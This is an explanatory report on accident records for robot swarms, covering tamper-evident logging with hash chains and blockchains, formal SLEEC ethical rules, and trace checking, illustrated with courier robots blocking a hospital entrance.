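Copying to neighbours suits a swarm better in principle. If each robot also stored the logs of three others, it would need 28.8 megabytes an hour, and a gigabyte would last about 35 hours. That is long enough to check the logs if a patient complains the next day. But a fire or flood that destroys one robot may also destroy the copies, because its neighbours are close by. Copying camera images would also put pictures of hospital visitors on four robots instead of one.

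### Many partial logs, one agreed history

Research on swarm protocols studies a more ambitious kind of copying, in which every event eventually reaches every member. The "swarms" in this research are distributed software systems rather than robot swarms, though the examples come from factories. In *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms* (2026), Furbach, Clorius and colleagues describe a warehouse where a transport vehicle requests a part, a forklift delivers it, and a door may close between requests. Each of these "machines" keeps its own log, adding its own events immediately and other machines' events as they arrive, and can keep working while disconnected.

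The machines therefore act on different, incomplete logs for a time. But they all order events the same way, usually by timestamp. Once every event has reached every machine, they all have the same log and agree on which events count as a valid run of the protocol. Furbach and colleagues call this property "eventual fidelity" and prove it for protocols that meet certain conditions.

This is attractive for an accident record because any surviving robot could supply the whole history. But the proof depends on every event getting through. If a robot breaks down before it passes on its last entries, the others will agree on a history that lacks those entries. The method would also need a lot of storage, since each of 100 robots would have to hold all 720 megabytes an hour, enough to fill a gigabyte in 83 minutes.

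The couriers can also agree on an order that is wrong. If they order events by timestamp, all five would put R4's broadcast at 11.8 s before R5's stop at 12.0 s, even if R5 had stopped first. The final log also doesn't show what R5 knew when it acted, because some entries listed before that action may have reached R5 after it. Investigators would need to know when each entry arrived in each log. In Furbach and colleagues' system, a machine responds to an event only when it reads and accepts it from its log, so the record should include the time of that step too.

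Another difficulty is that a swarm record has to keep events that the machines agree to ignore. If two forklifts answer the same request, the protocol counts one delivery and all the machines disregard the other. But the second forklift has still driven across the warehouse and may have hit somebody on the way.

### Where investigators look for drone data

Investigators of real drones rarely find all the evidence in one place. In *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, Mantas and Patsakis (2021) list as possible sources the drone's internal memory, its removable memory card, any extra computer on board, the ground station, the pilot's phone, captured network traffic and the manufacturer's cloud storage. They consider the ground station especially valuable because it holds most of the flight data and can often be linked to a person. If a drone is too damaged to read, there is a good chance another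 device has useful evidence.

The memory card is often the place to start. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) describes a drone that kept its flight log on a microSD card in the autopilot because the log was too large for the built-in memory. The investigators used the log to trace a flight of 2 minutes and 26 seconds.

Two copies of the same information can be useful even when neither is damaged. Kacianka and colleagues consider a drone that flies into restricted airspace, where the cause could be its pilot, an outside attacker or a fault such as a wrong position reading. An investigator could compare the commands the control station sent with those the drone received. A command in both logs points to the pilot, while one that appears only in the drone's log suggests an attacker. For the same reason, a swarm record needs to include operators' interventions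 as logged by both the console and the robots.

File formats can be a bigger obstacle than finding the device. Mantas and Patsakis report that the drone maker DJI stored flight logs in its own encrypted format, which investigators could read only with a tool built by researchers. Any change by the manufacturer could make such a tool useless. A swarm with robots from several makers might need several tools, and a delay with one would hold up the joint history.

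With a swarm, unlike a single drone, investigators also have to work out which robots' logs they need. After an incident in a city with hundreds of couriers, they would have to recall the robots that were nearby before their logs were overwritten. But investigators would normally rely on those logs to learn which robots were nearby. A short list of positions kept at a ground station, updated every minute or so, would probably be enough to decide which robots to recall.

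### Missing entries and silent robots

Some entries will be missing from almost any large swarm record, and investigators need to know which. Kekatos and colleagues have each robot number its events consecutively. If R5's log contains entries 118, 119 and 121, then entry 120 existed and is missing. If the log ends at 119, investigators cannot tell from the numbers alone whether anything followed.

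Each robot regularly sends a short message, called a beacon, with the time and the number of its latest event. If R5's last beacon gave the number 121 and its log stops at 119, two entries are missing. The beacon is the "heartbeat" from the exoskeleton exercise with an event number added. Each robot sends one per period, however many events it logs. If other robots store the beacons they hear, R4's log could show how much of R5's log is missing even after R5 has been destroyed.

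A robot that sends no beacons may have broken down, lost its radio link or been jammed. While the swarm is running, a monitor cannot tell these cases apart and has to decide how long to wait. Investigators can recover the robot afterwards and read its memory. An entry that arrives late is as useful to them as one that arrives on time, so the record has a permanent gap only where no copy of an entry survives.

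Numbers and beacons still do not show how many robots there were. If a sixth courier had stopped at the hospital and its log had never reached the investigators, the history would be wrong even if the other five logs were complete. Kekatos and colleagues therefore treat each robot's joining or leaving the group as an event that belongs in the evidence. Couriers come and go all day, so the record would need to include each robot's arrival in the area and its departure, with a unique identifier for the robot.

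Kekatos and colleagues removed evidence and silenced robots in experiments with a surveillance swarm that used a large language model for planning. A simpler coordinator reported no violation three times when one had occurred, while theirs never made this error. But their method assumes that robots do not falsify their own entries. Someone who could delete entry 120 from R5's memory and renumber the rest, including the beacons, would leave no gap in the numbering.

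## Protecting the record against tampering

Cryptography can show that a log has been renumbered or otherwise altered, as long as someone beyond the forger's reach holds a small piece of data from before the change.

### Who might change the record

The robots' maker has a motive and the means to tamper with the record. If a software fault contributed to the blockage at the hospital, the maker could change the version number in R5's log, or cut the log short, to avoid paying for the delay. In *Black Block Recorder*, White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) warn of collusion between a robot and its maker after an accident, and of strangers who get unsupervised access to robots in public places.

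The courier company might want to delete an alert from the console's log so that its operator seems to have had no warning. An intruder who steered a robot into the crowd would want to erase the commands. Attackers commonly cover their tracks this way, according to *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues, 2024). Someone who still controlled R4 could also make it log an "entrance full" broadcast that it never sent, shifting the blame to R5.

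Passwords do little to stop the maker or the company from tampering with the logs, because both normally have access to them. A more realistic aim is a tamper-evident record, which lets investigators detect a later change or deletion even if nobody could prevent it.

### Hashes, chains, signatures and trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. But a hash stored beside an entry protects it no better than the draft standard's checksum, because a forger can replace both the entry and its hash.

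In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. The table shows three entries from R5's log, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry in R5's log | Original hash | Hash after changing entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:00:10.0, driving to the entrance | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 10:00:11.9, "entrance full" received from R4 | 40b9 | d25a |
| 3. 10:00:12.0, stopped, person within 1 m | e863 | 1f07 |

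Suppose the company changes "entrance full" to "battery low", so that R5 seems to have had no warning. If it leaves the hashes alone, entry 2 no longer matches 40b9. If it replaces 40b9 with d25a, entry 3 no longer matches e863. The company can recalculate that hash too and get a consistent chain. But this chain ends in 1f07, so anyone who kept a copy of e863 can show that the log has changed.

One saved hash therefore protects every entry up to that point, however long the log is. It also shows if the log has been shortened, because a chain that stops at entry 2 never reaches e863. Entries written after the last saved hash are not protected this way.

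A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign a hash. R5 calculates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, an outsider cannot sign a forged hash in R5's name. But the maker may have installed that key, and could then sign a second version of the log at any time. An outside copy of the hash is therefore still needed.

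With a simple chain, investigators who want to check only R5's stop against the final hash also need every later entry, which may include pictures of hospital visitors. A Merkle tree avoids this. For eight entries, the recorder hashes each one separately, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the company hands over that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. With a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. The recorder should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could guess a stock phrase such as "person within 1 m" and test the guess by hashing it.

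### What a blockchain adds

Somebody outside the company has to hold the hash, but the people involved may not agree on whom to trust. They could instead use a blockchain, a ledger that several parties keep jointly. The parties collect new entries into blocks, link the blocks with hashes and follow a fixed procedure to agree on the next block. The courier company, the hospital, an insurer and the city council could each keep a copy containing R5's hash. To replace the hash later, the company would need enough of the others to help it override the rest.

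Anyone can take part in a public blockchain such as Ethereum, while a permissioned one admits only approved members. This restriction makes it cheaper to run, but White and colleagues caution that trust can weaken if there are too few members or one of them dominates. Both kinds can run smart contracts, which are programs that enforce rules on the ledger. For example, a smart contract might allow only R5's recorder to add to R5's record.

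A blockchain permanently records the order in which hashes arrived, but it doesn't correct the robots' clocks. Some cases don't need a blockchain. If everyone trusted the safety regulator, each robot could send it a hash every minute, and this much simpler system would make forgery about as hard.

### The Black Block Recorder

White and colleagues built their recorder as an extension of the standard recording tool for ROS 2. It keeps a separate chain for each stream of data, such as laser readings or positions. Each hash comes from a keyed hash function, HMAC, with the previous hash as the key:

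*hᵢ* = HMAC(*hᵢ₋₁*, *messageᵢ*)

The first value is random, so two logs that begin with the same messages don't produce the same hashes. The chains are also linked at their starting points, so removing a whole stream would leave a mismatch. White and colleagues considered a tree structure, but adding an entry to a tree takes more work as the log grows, while adding one to a chain always takes the same amount. This matters because robots have less computing power to spare than investigators do.

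In this design, the recorder runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of the computer that the robot's other software cannot alter. The recorder and the robot each sign what they send to the ledger with their own key, so a forger would need both keys to add a false entry. If the recorder detects a possible intruder, it can permanently close the record so that stolen keys cannot be used to add to it.

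The ledger holds "checkpoints", each containing a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte sequence number, along with basic details such as the name and format of each data stream. The messages stay only in the log file. This keeps pictures of patients off a permanent shared record, but it also means the ledger can't replace a lost log. If someone destroyed R5's memory, investigators could learn from the ledger roughly how many messages were missing, but not what was in them.

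The robot doesn't have to publish every checkpoint. Every message goes into the chain, so a published hash also covers the messages since the previously published hash. If the robot publishes fewer checkpoints, investigators can still detect a change but can't locate it as precisely.

In tests on a laptop processor, the recorder lost about as many messages as the standard tool. White and colleagues also estimated the network traffic for a TurtleBot3, a small research robot that writes 1.4 megabytes a second across 20 data streams. Publishing every checkpoint would take about 400 kilobits a second. Publishing one checkpoint per stream per second would take 110 kilobits a second, and the ledger would grow by less than a kilobyte a second.

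That is about 1% of the TurtleBot's own data, but it would be a lot for a swarm with small logs. A hundred couriers publishing at the same rate would need 11 megabits a second. Sending their complete logs, at ten 200-byte records a second each, would take about a seventh of that. Most of the 11 megabits is overhead, because a signed batch containing a single 36-byte checkpoint takes at least 965 bytes.

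If each robot instead sent one such batch every ten seconds, all 100 together would need only about 77 kilobits a second, but new records would stay unprotected for longer. If R5 published a checkpoint at 10:00:10, someone who took over its recorder at 10:00:19 could still rewrite the record of the stop at 10:00:12.

These figures leave out the work of agreeing on blocks. *Black Block Recorder*, White and Caiazza's slides for a talk on the same system, lists measuring that work and finding how far the system scales as future tasks. The published results therefore don't show how many robots one ledger could serve.

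### A recorder in a simulated hospital

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues also chain hashes of ROS 2 messages, but they store the hashes on Ethereum, where anyone can check whether a given hash is present. They tested their system on a simulated robot in a simulated hospital, using a program in place of the Ethereum network, so the results don't include the real network's fees and delays.

The robot had to visit three places. In one scenario the way was clear, and in another an obstacle forced a detour to the second place. In the hardest scenario, a further obstacle blocked the only door to the first place, so the robot had to give up that goal and go on to the others. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues compared ordinary recording with five ways of choosing which messages to hash. They ran each of the six methods six times per scenario, for a total of 108 runs.

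| Messages hashed | Messages lost, compared with ordinary recording | Messages left without a hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 30% in some of the busiest streams | 90% |
| 1 in 50 | Under 10% in every stream | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | Under 5% in every stream | 99% |

Processor use stayed at around 30% with every method, memory use differed by no more than half a gigabyte, and network traffic stayed below 0.2 megabytes a second. With hashing, the recorder wrote about as much to disk as without it, or less, but this may be partly because it had lost some messages. The computer had six processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, far more than a cheap courier robot would carry.

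The right-hand column matters more than these overheads. The Black Block Recorder puts every message into its chain and saves effort by publishing fewer hashes. By contrast, the algorithm that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues describe chains only one message in every 100, so a forger could change the other 99 without breaking the chain.

They also tried a method that hashes every message in the slowest streams and only one in a thousand in the fastest. This makes sense for position data, where one altered value would stand out among its neighbours. But the stream with the robot's decision steps averages 2.7 messages a second, so the method hashes only one in ten of them. For an ethical black box, it would be better to hash every decision message and fewer camera messages.

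### Ledgers that swarms run themselves

Robots can also keep a blockchain among themselves. Researchers have built several such systems, but they designed them to secure a swarm's coordination or membership rather than to help investigate incidents.

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran Ethereum on 12 small wheeled robots with cheap computers. The robots had to agree on the colour of a marked panel. Each one submitted its camera reading with a vote and a deposit of reputation tokens, and the ledger stored these reports in order. Once the deposits passed two-thirds of the possible total, the majority of the deposited tokens decided the result. A higher threshold would let less than a third of the swarm block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would let less than a third form a majority and force a false result. The system can therefore tolerate up to a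 third of the swarm, or four of the 12 robots, being faulty or hostile.

In 160 runs with one to four attackers, the real robots never accepted a false colour. Pacheco and colleagues also ran 400 longer simulations with four attackers each. The attackers took over in five of them and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. With four attackers, one honest robot's bad camera reading can be enough to change the result.

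Such a ledger would give the hospital's investigators the robots' reports and votes, but not the sensor data behind their movements, which they would also need. A new block took 5.5 seconds on average to reach a robot, so when R5 stopped at 12 s, it might not yet have received a block recording R4's arrival at 9 s. The robots can also delete old blocks to save space, which makes sense for coordination but could destroy evidence.

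In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) let robots vote on which members to expel from a swarm that new robots can join. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes its decisions through smart contracts. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and a smart contract expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. New members must contribute a set number of valid sensor estimates before they can vote.

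That waiting period made a large difference. In one set of simulations, a healthy swarm of 12 robots faced a stream of hostile newcomers. When newcomers had to supply ten estimates, the hostile share rose as high as 80% but fell below a third by the end, after newcomers had stopped arriving. When one estimate was enough, the newcomers voted out honest robots and at times made up the whole swarm. Losing honest robots could also stop block production, which prevented further expulsions. Tests with eight real robots, with one run per setting, followed a broadly similar course.

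Zakir and colleagues expect auditors to benefit from a permanent record of who proposed a decision and who voted for it. But each robot keeps its method of detecting suspects private, so that attackers can't learn to evade it. Investigators could see that one robot had voted to expel another, but they would need the voting robot's own log to find out why.

### When the network splits

Suppose R4 and R5 lose contact with the other three robots. Both groups may keep adding blocks, creating two versions of the ledger, known as a fork. Under the rules Zakir and colleagues use, a robot that has written a block must wait for several more before it writes another, so R4 and R5 could add one block each and would then have to stop. When contact returns, the robots compare the two versions' scores. A block counts two points if a robot wrote it on its own turn, and one point otherwise. All the robots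 adopt the version with more points and drop the competing blocks.

In the warehouse protocols of Furbach and colleagues, by contrast, the machines merge their logs after a break. Falcone, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Blockchain Design for an Embedded System*, see the loss of blocks as a problem for their robots, which climb over lattice structures and map them, because the lost data was hard to collect. They had not yet built a way to merge two chains. The processor was also too slow for SHA-256, so they used a hash function that gives no real protection against forgery, and the robot lost the whole chain whenever its power went off.

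A fork does less harm if the ledger holds only hashes, because R4 and R5 still have their logs on board and can republish the hashes once they are back in contact. Until then, nobody outside has a copy of the hashes, so an intruder could jam R5's radio to gain time to rewrite its log. Each robot should also keep the dropped blocks in its own log, because they show which history it treated as agreed while it was cut off.

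### Intact but false

All these methods protect an entry only from the moment the recorder hashes it. If dirt on R5's infrared sensor gives a reading of 870 when nobody is there, R5 will log "person within 1 m", hash the entry and sign it. Every later check will confirm that the entry is intact. A dishonest robot can also sign a false entry, and Pacheco and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to distinguish this from a sensor fault. The secure enclave doesn't prevent false entries, because the recorder inside it still gets its data from the robot's sensors.

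The obvious remedy is to compare R5's log with its neighbours' logs. Falcone and colleagues built a simple form of this into their ledger, which accepts a reading only if two robots examine the same spot, report the same result and pass a hardware check. If the robots disagree, the system flags both and leaves out their readings. Leaving them out of an accident record would be a mistake, because the disagreement is evidence and might be the first sign of a dirty sensor.

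The parts present in a lattice stay the same between two visits, but people move. The couriers' clocks may differ by half a second, and in that time someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 70 centimetres, most of the one-metre distance at which the robots stop. R4's log could therefore help confirm that somebody was near the door, but rarely that the person was within a metre of R5.

Messages are much easier to compare. If R4 signs "entrance full" and R5 stores the signed message, R4's owner can't easily deny that R4 sent it. If R5 returns a signed acknowledgement, R5's owner can't easily deny that the message arrived. If the robots come from two companies, neither company could then hide the exchange by changing only its own log.

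A robot that disagrees with the rest may be right. Zakir and colleagues' robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white. The white tiles lay in clusters, so honest robots in different places saw different amounts, and some were expelled. R5 may likewise have been the only courier with a person close by.

Agreement among the five couriers also proves little if they all have the same camera and software, because they may all mistake the same reflection for a person. Pacheco and colleagues want swarms to include robots from several owners, partly to avoid such shared biases. A camera over the door would be a better check on the couriers than a sixth robot of the same model.

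Robots may also agree because one has copied another. Pacheco and colleagues worry that robots could wait for others' reports and repeat them to gain reputation. They propose, but have not built, a system in which robots submit encrypted votes and reveal them only after reporting closes. Publishing hashes protects logs in a similar way, because R5's owner commits to one version before seeing what investigators find in R4's log. Five matching logs are therefore much stronger evidence if their hashes were published at 10:00:20 than if the company first produces the logs a week later.

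## Writing ethical rules that a record can be checked against

Investigators could establish from an intact swarm record that robots blocked the hospital entrance for 18 seconds, but they also need a rule to judge whether that was wrong. "Do not obstruct care" is too vague for this, because robots do not log events called "obstructing" or "care".

### From a principle to a rule

The best-developed way to bridge this gap is to write SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Beverley Townsend and colleagues published the method in 2022, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users starts from a list of what the robot can sense and do. The group picks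 the principles that these abilities affect, then looks for an observable proxy for each one. For ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home, the proxy for the user's autonomy was their assent, which the robot can ask for and recognise by voice.

For the couriers, the group should also include hospital staff and a patient representative. A reasonable proxy for "do not obstruct care" is free passage through the entrance. The robots cannot measure that directly, but they can log when they start waiting and when they leave. The group then has to decide how many waiting robots block the entrance (four, in this case), how long a blockage is tolerable and when the rule should not apply.

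A rule may require an ability that the robot lacks, such as counting other robots. The designers can add the ability or change the rule. If no combination of abilities and rules works, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a valid result.

### When, then, unless

Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, created a small formal language for these rules. It distinguishes events, which happen at a particular moment, from measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. One of their rules is for a firefighting drone:

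> when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
> unless personNearby then GoHome
> unless temperature > 35

When the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm. If a person is nearby, a loud alarm would be antisocial, so the drone must fly home instead. If the temperature is above 35°C, which suggests a fire, the drone may film without doing either.

A rule can also set a time limit with "within" and a fallback with "otherwise". For example, a rule might require the drone to sound the alarm within two seconds or, otherwise, go home. Prohibitions always need a time limit, as in "not GoHome within 5 minutes", because without one the drone could never go home again.

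In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translate "X unless Y" as "if not Y, then X". They do this because a sentence like "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she attends when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. An exception with no alternative action cancels the duty without replacing it.

When a rule has several exceptions, their order matters, but researchers interpret that order differently. Under Yaman and colleagues' definition, the last exception that is true applies. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the same drone rule, but in its program a later exception counts only if the earlier ones are also true. Suppose the camera starts at 40°C with nobody nearby, and the drone sounds no alarm.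 The drone has broken the rule under the second interpretation but not under the first. Anyone who writes rules for later investigations should therefore state which interpretation applies.

### Finding rules that clash

Yaman and colleagues check rules in pairs. They translate each rule into a mathematical model of the event sequences it allows, and a program then searches for situations in which the robot cannot obey both rules.

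The drone had four sample rules. The check showed that one was redundant, because it required an alarm with no deadline and another rule required the same alarm within two seconds. An added rule then required the drone to go home within a minute if its battery was critical and the temperature was below 25°C. This conflicted with the ban on going home for five minutes after an alarm. If the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone's deadline for going home comes 47 seconds later, while the ban still applies.

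The same method can test a robot's design against the rules. A simple design for the drone broke the five-minute ban by flying home as soon as the battery ran low. Yaman and colleagues also wrote four rules for a robot that helps people dress, with advice from experts in ethics and law. The rules didn't conflict with each other, but the robot's design broke the fourth. That rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before the robot calls for support, but an engineer had added a requirement to call within one minute of a fall. The robot could not meet both requirements if the user fell and then abandoned dressing.

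Pairwise checks can miss problems that involve three or more rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) therefore analyse the whole set at once in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. They examined 233 rules from nine case studies, ranging from a driver-monitoring system to drones that detect tree disease, and found 62 issues. The ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others who wrote the rules co-authored the paper but did not develop the method. The results show that even careful rule-writers commonly make mistakes, but they don't show how well people outside the project could use the tool.

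*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the tool that offers five checks. One finds conflicts that arise in every situation where a rule applies, another finds conflicts that arise only in some of those situations, and a third finds redundancy. The other two find rule sets that permit something harmful or prevent the robot from doing something it needs to do.

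That last check found a serious flaw in ALMI's rules. The robot had to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not have called for help in that case. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, so the robot must be able to tell whether someone is responsive.

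### SLEEC@run.time

De Sanctis and colleagues use SLEEC rules to control a robot while it is working. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, turns each rule into part of an Abstract State Machine, a formal model made of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, change that value". Engineers can analyse the model for errors and then run it alongside the robot. The model repeatedly reads the current conditions, such as the time of day or whether the patient is exercising, and works out what the rules require. The system then sends the robot the corresponding tasks, which override its own plan.

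*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with nine rules for a robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One rule covers a patient who is not exercising. The robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement. If it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants to do. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

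Later exceptions depend on earlier ones, so the robot reaches the last step only with a patient who did too few repetitions and has already been encouraged. If a patient finished every repetition and then felt ill, this rule would have the robot show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they say that other parts of the robot's software should handle severe problems. An investigator would therefore need to know what those parts do before concluding that the robot behaved acceptably.

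In 750 simulated situations, the system always selected the expected action, on average 76 milliseconds after the conditions changed. The expected actions came from the rules themselves, so this is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but it doesn't test whether the rules are right. Four experts reviewed the rules and, after some changes, generally approved of them. All four had published research on SLEEC methods, so they may have been more sympathetic than nurses or patients would be.

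De Sanctis and colleagues also tested 110 artificial rule sets and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This is unlikely to matter for a few dozen rules. They demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet handle time limits.

SLEEC@run.time steers behaviour during operation, so using it to check a finished record would extend its use. Investigators could feed the conditions from R5's log into the model and compare the actions it requires with those R5 took. They would need the rules in force that morning, because engineers can replace the model while the robot is running. The log should therefore include the versions of both the rules and the software.

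### Two rules for the hospital entrance

Suppose the group for the courier robots agrees on two rules:

- **Rule A:** A robot stops within 0.5 seconds when a person is within 1 metre.
- **Rule B:** A blocked entrance is cleared within 10 seconds, unless an emergency stop is in force.

Temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, makes these precise enough for a program to test:

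- **Rule A:** □(*pᵢ* → ◇[0, 0.5] *sᵢ*)
- **Rule B:** □(*b* → ◇[0, 10] (¬*b* ∨ *e*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment |
| ◇[0, 10] | At some moment between now and 10 seconds from now |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be too |
| ¬ | Not |
| ∨ | Or |
| *pᵢ* | A person is within 1 metre of robot *i* |
| *sᵢ* | Robot *i* is standing still |
| *b* | Four or more robots are waiting in the entrance |
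| *e* | An emergency stop is in force |

Rule A applies to one robot at a time. To test it for R5, investigators replace *i* with 5 and need to know only what happened to R5. For five robots, they run five separate tests.

Rule B is a swarm-level rule, meaning it applies to the group as a whole. Its formula has no *i*, and the value of *b* depends on how many robots are waiting. R5 adds only one to that number when it waits, so its log alone cannot show whether the entrance was blocked. All five robots could obey Rule A while the group broke Rule B.

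Writing a rule as a formula requires choices that the English wording leaves open. In Rule B, an emergency stop excuses the robots even if it begins after the entrance is blocked, and the 10-second limit restarts when the stop ends. In Feng and colleagues' version of the SLEEC language, an exception counts only if it is true when the rule is triggered, so a stop ordered three seconds into the blockage would not excuse the robots.

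Rule A would let a robot keep creeping towards someone as long as it paused for an instant every half second. A companion rule could prevent this by forbidding the robot to move off while anyone is within a metre. But that rule can conflict with Rule B. If people stay within a metre of four waiting robots for more than 10 seconds, those robots must stay where they are, so the entrance cannot clear.

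Yaman and colleagues' tool would probably miss this clash because it compares only rules that mention the same event. One rule would forbid "MoveOff" and the other would require "EntranceCleared", so somebody would have to specify that "EntranceCleared" depends on "MoveOff" for the tool to detect the clash.

It would be better to leave Rule B alone and add a rule that a fourth courier must wait farther away, so that the clash is less likely. Adding "unless people are near the robots" to Rule B could excuse the hospital blockage entirely, since every robot there had stopped for people.

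### What the robots must have logged

The formulas also show which data investigators need, so a courier company can work this out before the robots go into service.

| Data | To test Rule A on R5 | To test Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest person | From R5 | Not needed |
| Whether the wheels are turning | From R5 | Not needed if waiting times are logged |
| Start, end and place of each wait | Not needed | From every robot at the entrance |
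| List of robots present | Not needed | Complete, including any that have since disappeared |
| Largest difference between clocks | Not needed if R5 uses one clock for everything | Needed |
| Start and end of any emergency stop | Not needed | From the console and the robots |
| Rule version and limits | Needed | Needed |

The draft standard's default of one entry every two seconds is far too slow for Rule A. R5 could take more than a second to stop without its log showing the delay. Ten entries a second would time each change to within a tenth of a second, which is enough unless R5 stopped very close to the limit. R5 would also have to log what it had detected and the distance in metres, not only a raw infrared reading.

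For Rule B, an entry every two seconds is usually enough, because the limit is 10 seconds. Investigators also need every robot's log, which is a harder requirement to meet. If one log is missing, they may count three robots instead of four. They also need each robot's position to tell which robots were in the entrance and which were across the street.

Feng and colleagues define exactly when a sequence of events obeys or breaks a rule, which is what a checking program needs. But their definition assumes that every measure has a known value at every point in the sequence. Real logs have gaps, so a checking program also needs a way to report that the result is undetermined.

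### Can a formula capture dignity?

A common objection is that values such as dignity and fairness depend too much on context to be turned into rules like these. Calinescu and colleagues accept much of this objection. They quote Alan Turing's view that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances, and admit that it is hard to know when a rule set is sufficient. People may also interpret the same value differently, and values can conflict.

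The ALMI robot's original rule used a person's assent as a proxy for autonomy. This is a good proxy when the person can answer, but the robot would have left an unconscious person on the floor. The tool found the flaw only because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to call for help when a person doesn't respond, a requirement the tool could not have derived from the word "autonomy".

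Sharp limits are another weakness. Rule A requires a robot to stop for a person at 0.99 metres but not for one at 1.01 metres, though the difference hardly matters ethically. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Someone at 1.01 metres might then count as almost fully "near". This could help a robot weigh a dilemma, but to reach a verdict, investigators would still have to decide how serious a partial breach must be before it counts.

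The best reply to the objection is that a rule can be useful without capturing the whole value. Fairness, for example, might require much more than serving people in order. But if a resident has waited 30 minutes and the couriers are supposed to serve them before anyone who asked later, investigators can identify a clear breach from the request and delivery times without a complete theory of fairness.

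Breaking a well-chosen rule is good evidence that something went wrong, but obeying every rule doesn't prove that the robots behaved ethically. For example, the couriers could serve every request in the right order and still never visit the poorer streets, because the company sent them elsewhere. The company should therefore not present a record with no violations as proof of fair treatment.

### Who sets the limits

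The verdict can depend on the choice of limits. If Rule B allowed 20 seconds instead of 10, an 18-second blockage would be acceptable. The courier company would want the higher limit, and after an incident every party would know which limit favored it.

A limit can also be set in the program and not in the written rule. One of the rehabilitation robot's rules applies when a room is "too warm", which the program defines as 26°C or more. That threshold may be reasonable, but it affects patients, so doctors or nurses should approve it as well as the rule's wording.

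Where the law or a binding standard sets a limit, the group has to follow it. Calinescu and colleagues list the EU's AI Act and data protection law among the inputs for ALMI, along with international standards and guidance from regulators. They also point out that general principles give little guidance on how to apply them to a particular robot. They want regulators and users to help write the rules, but they do not say who makes the final decision, and they leave how to settle disagreements to further research.

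For the hospital, safety engineers could propose the distance and stopping time in Rule A, subject to any legal requirements, because these depend on the robot's speed and brakes. The hospital should set the 10 seconds in Rule B, since it controls the entrance and its staff know how much delay a patient can safely bear. On a public pavement, the council would more naturally set that time.

In the SLEEC language, Yaman and colleagues allow a rule to contain a named constant whose value is left open until deployment, as with the drone's alarm deadline. The company could write one rule for all its customers and let each hospital supply its own limit. Each hospital should sign and date its choice before the first robot arrives, and keep a copy that the company cannot change.

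## Checking the recorded behaviour against the rules

Once investigators have an intact swarm record and rules written as formulas, a program can check whether the robots followed the rules. Computer scientists call this trace checking or path checking. The verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or "inconclusive", and a good checker also lists the log entries that prove it.

### How trace checking works

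The program first turns the log entries into statements that are either true or false at each moment. Rule B allows a blocked entrance 10 seconds to clear, so the program needs *b*, which is true while four or more robots are waiting there, and *e*, which is true during an emergency stop. No robot logs *b*, so the program counts the waiting robots, adding one whenever a robot starts waiting and subtracting one whenever a robot moves off. At the hospital, the count reaches four at 9 s and falls to three at 27 s. The console's log contains no emergency stop, so *e* is always false.

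The program then evaluates the formula, starting with its smallest parts. It checks whether each part is true at each entry in the record, then uses the results to evaluate the next larger part. *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (Bundala and Ouaknine, 2013) describes this standard method.

The innermost part of Rule B, □(*b* → ◇[0, 10] (¬*b* ∨ *e*)), is ¬*b* ∨ *e*, which means that the entrance is clear or a stop is in force. With ◇[0, 10] added, the statement is true if ¬*b* ∨ *e* is true now or at some entry in the next 10 seconds.

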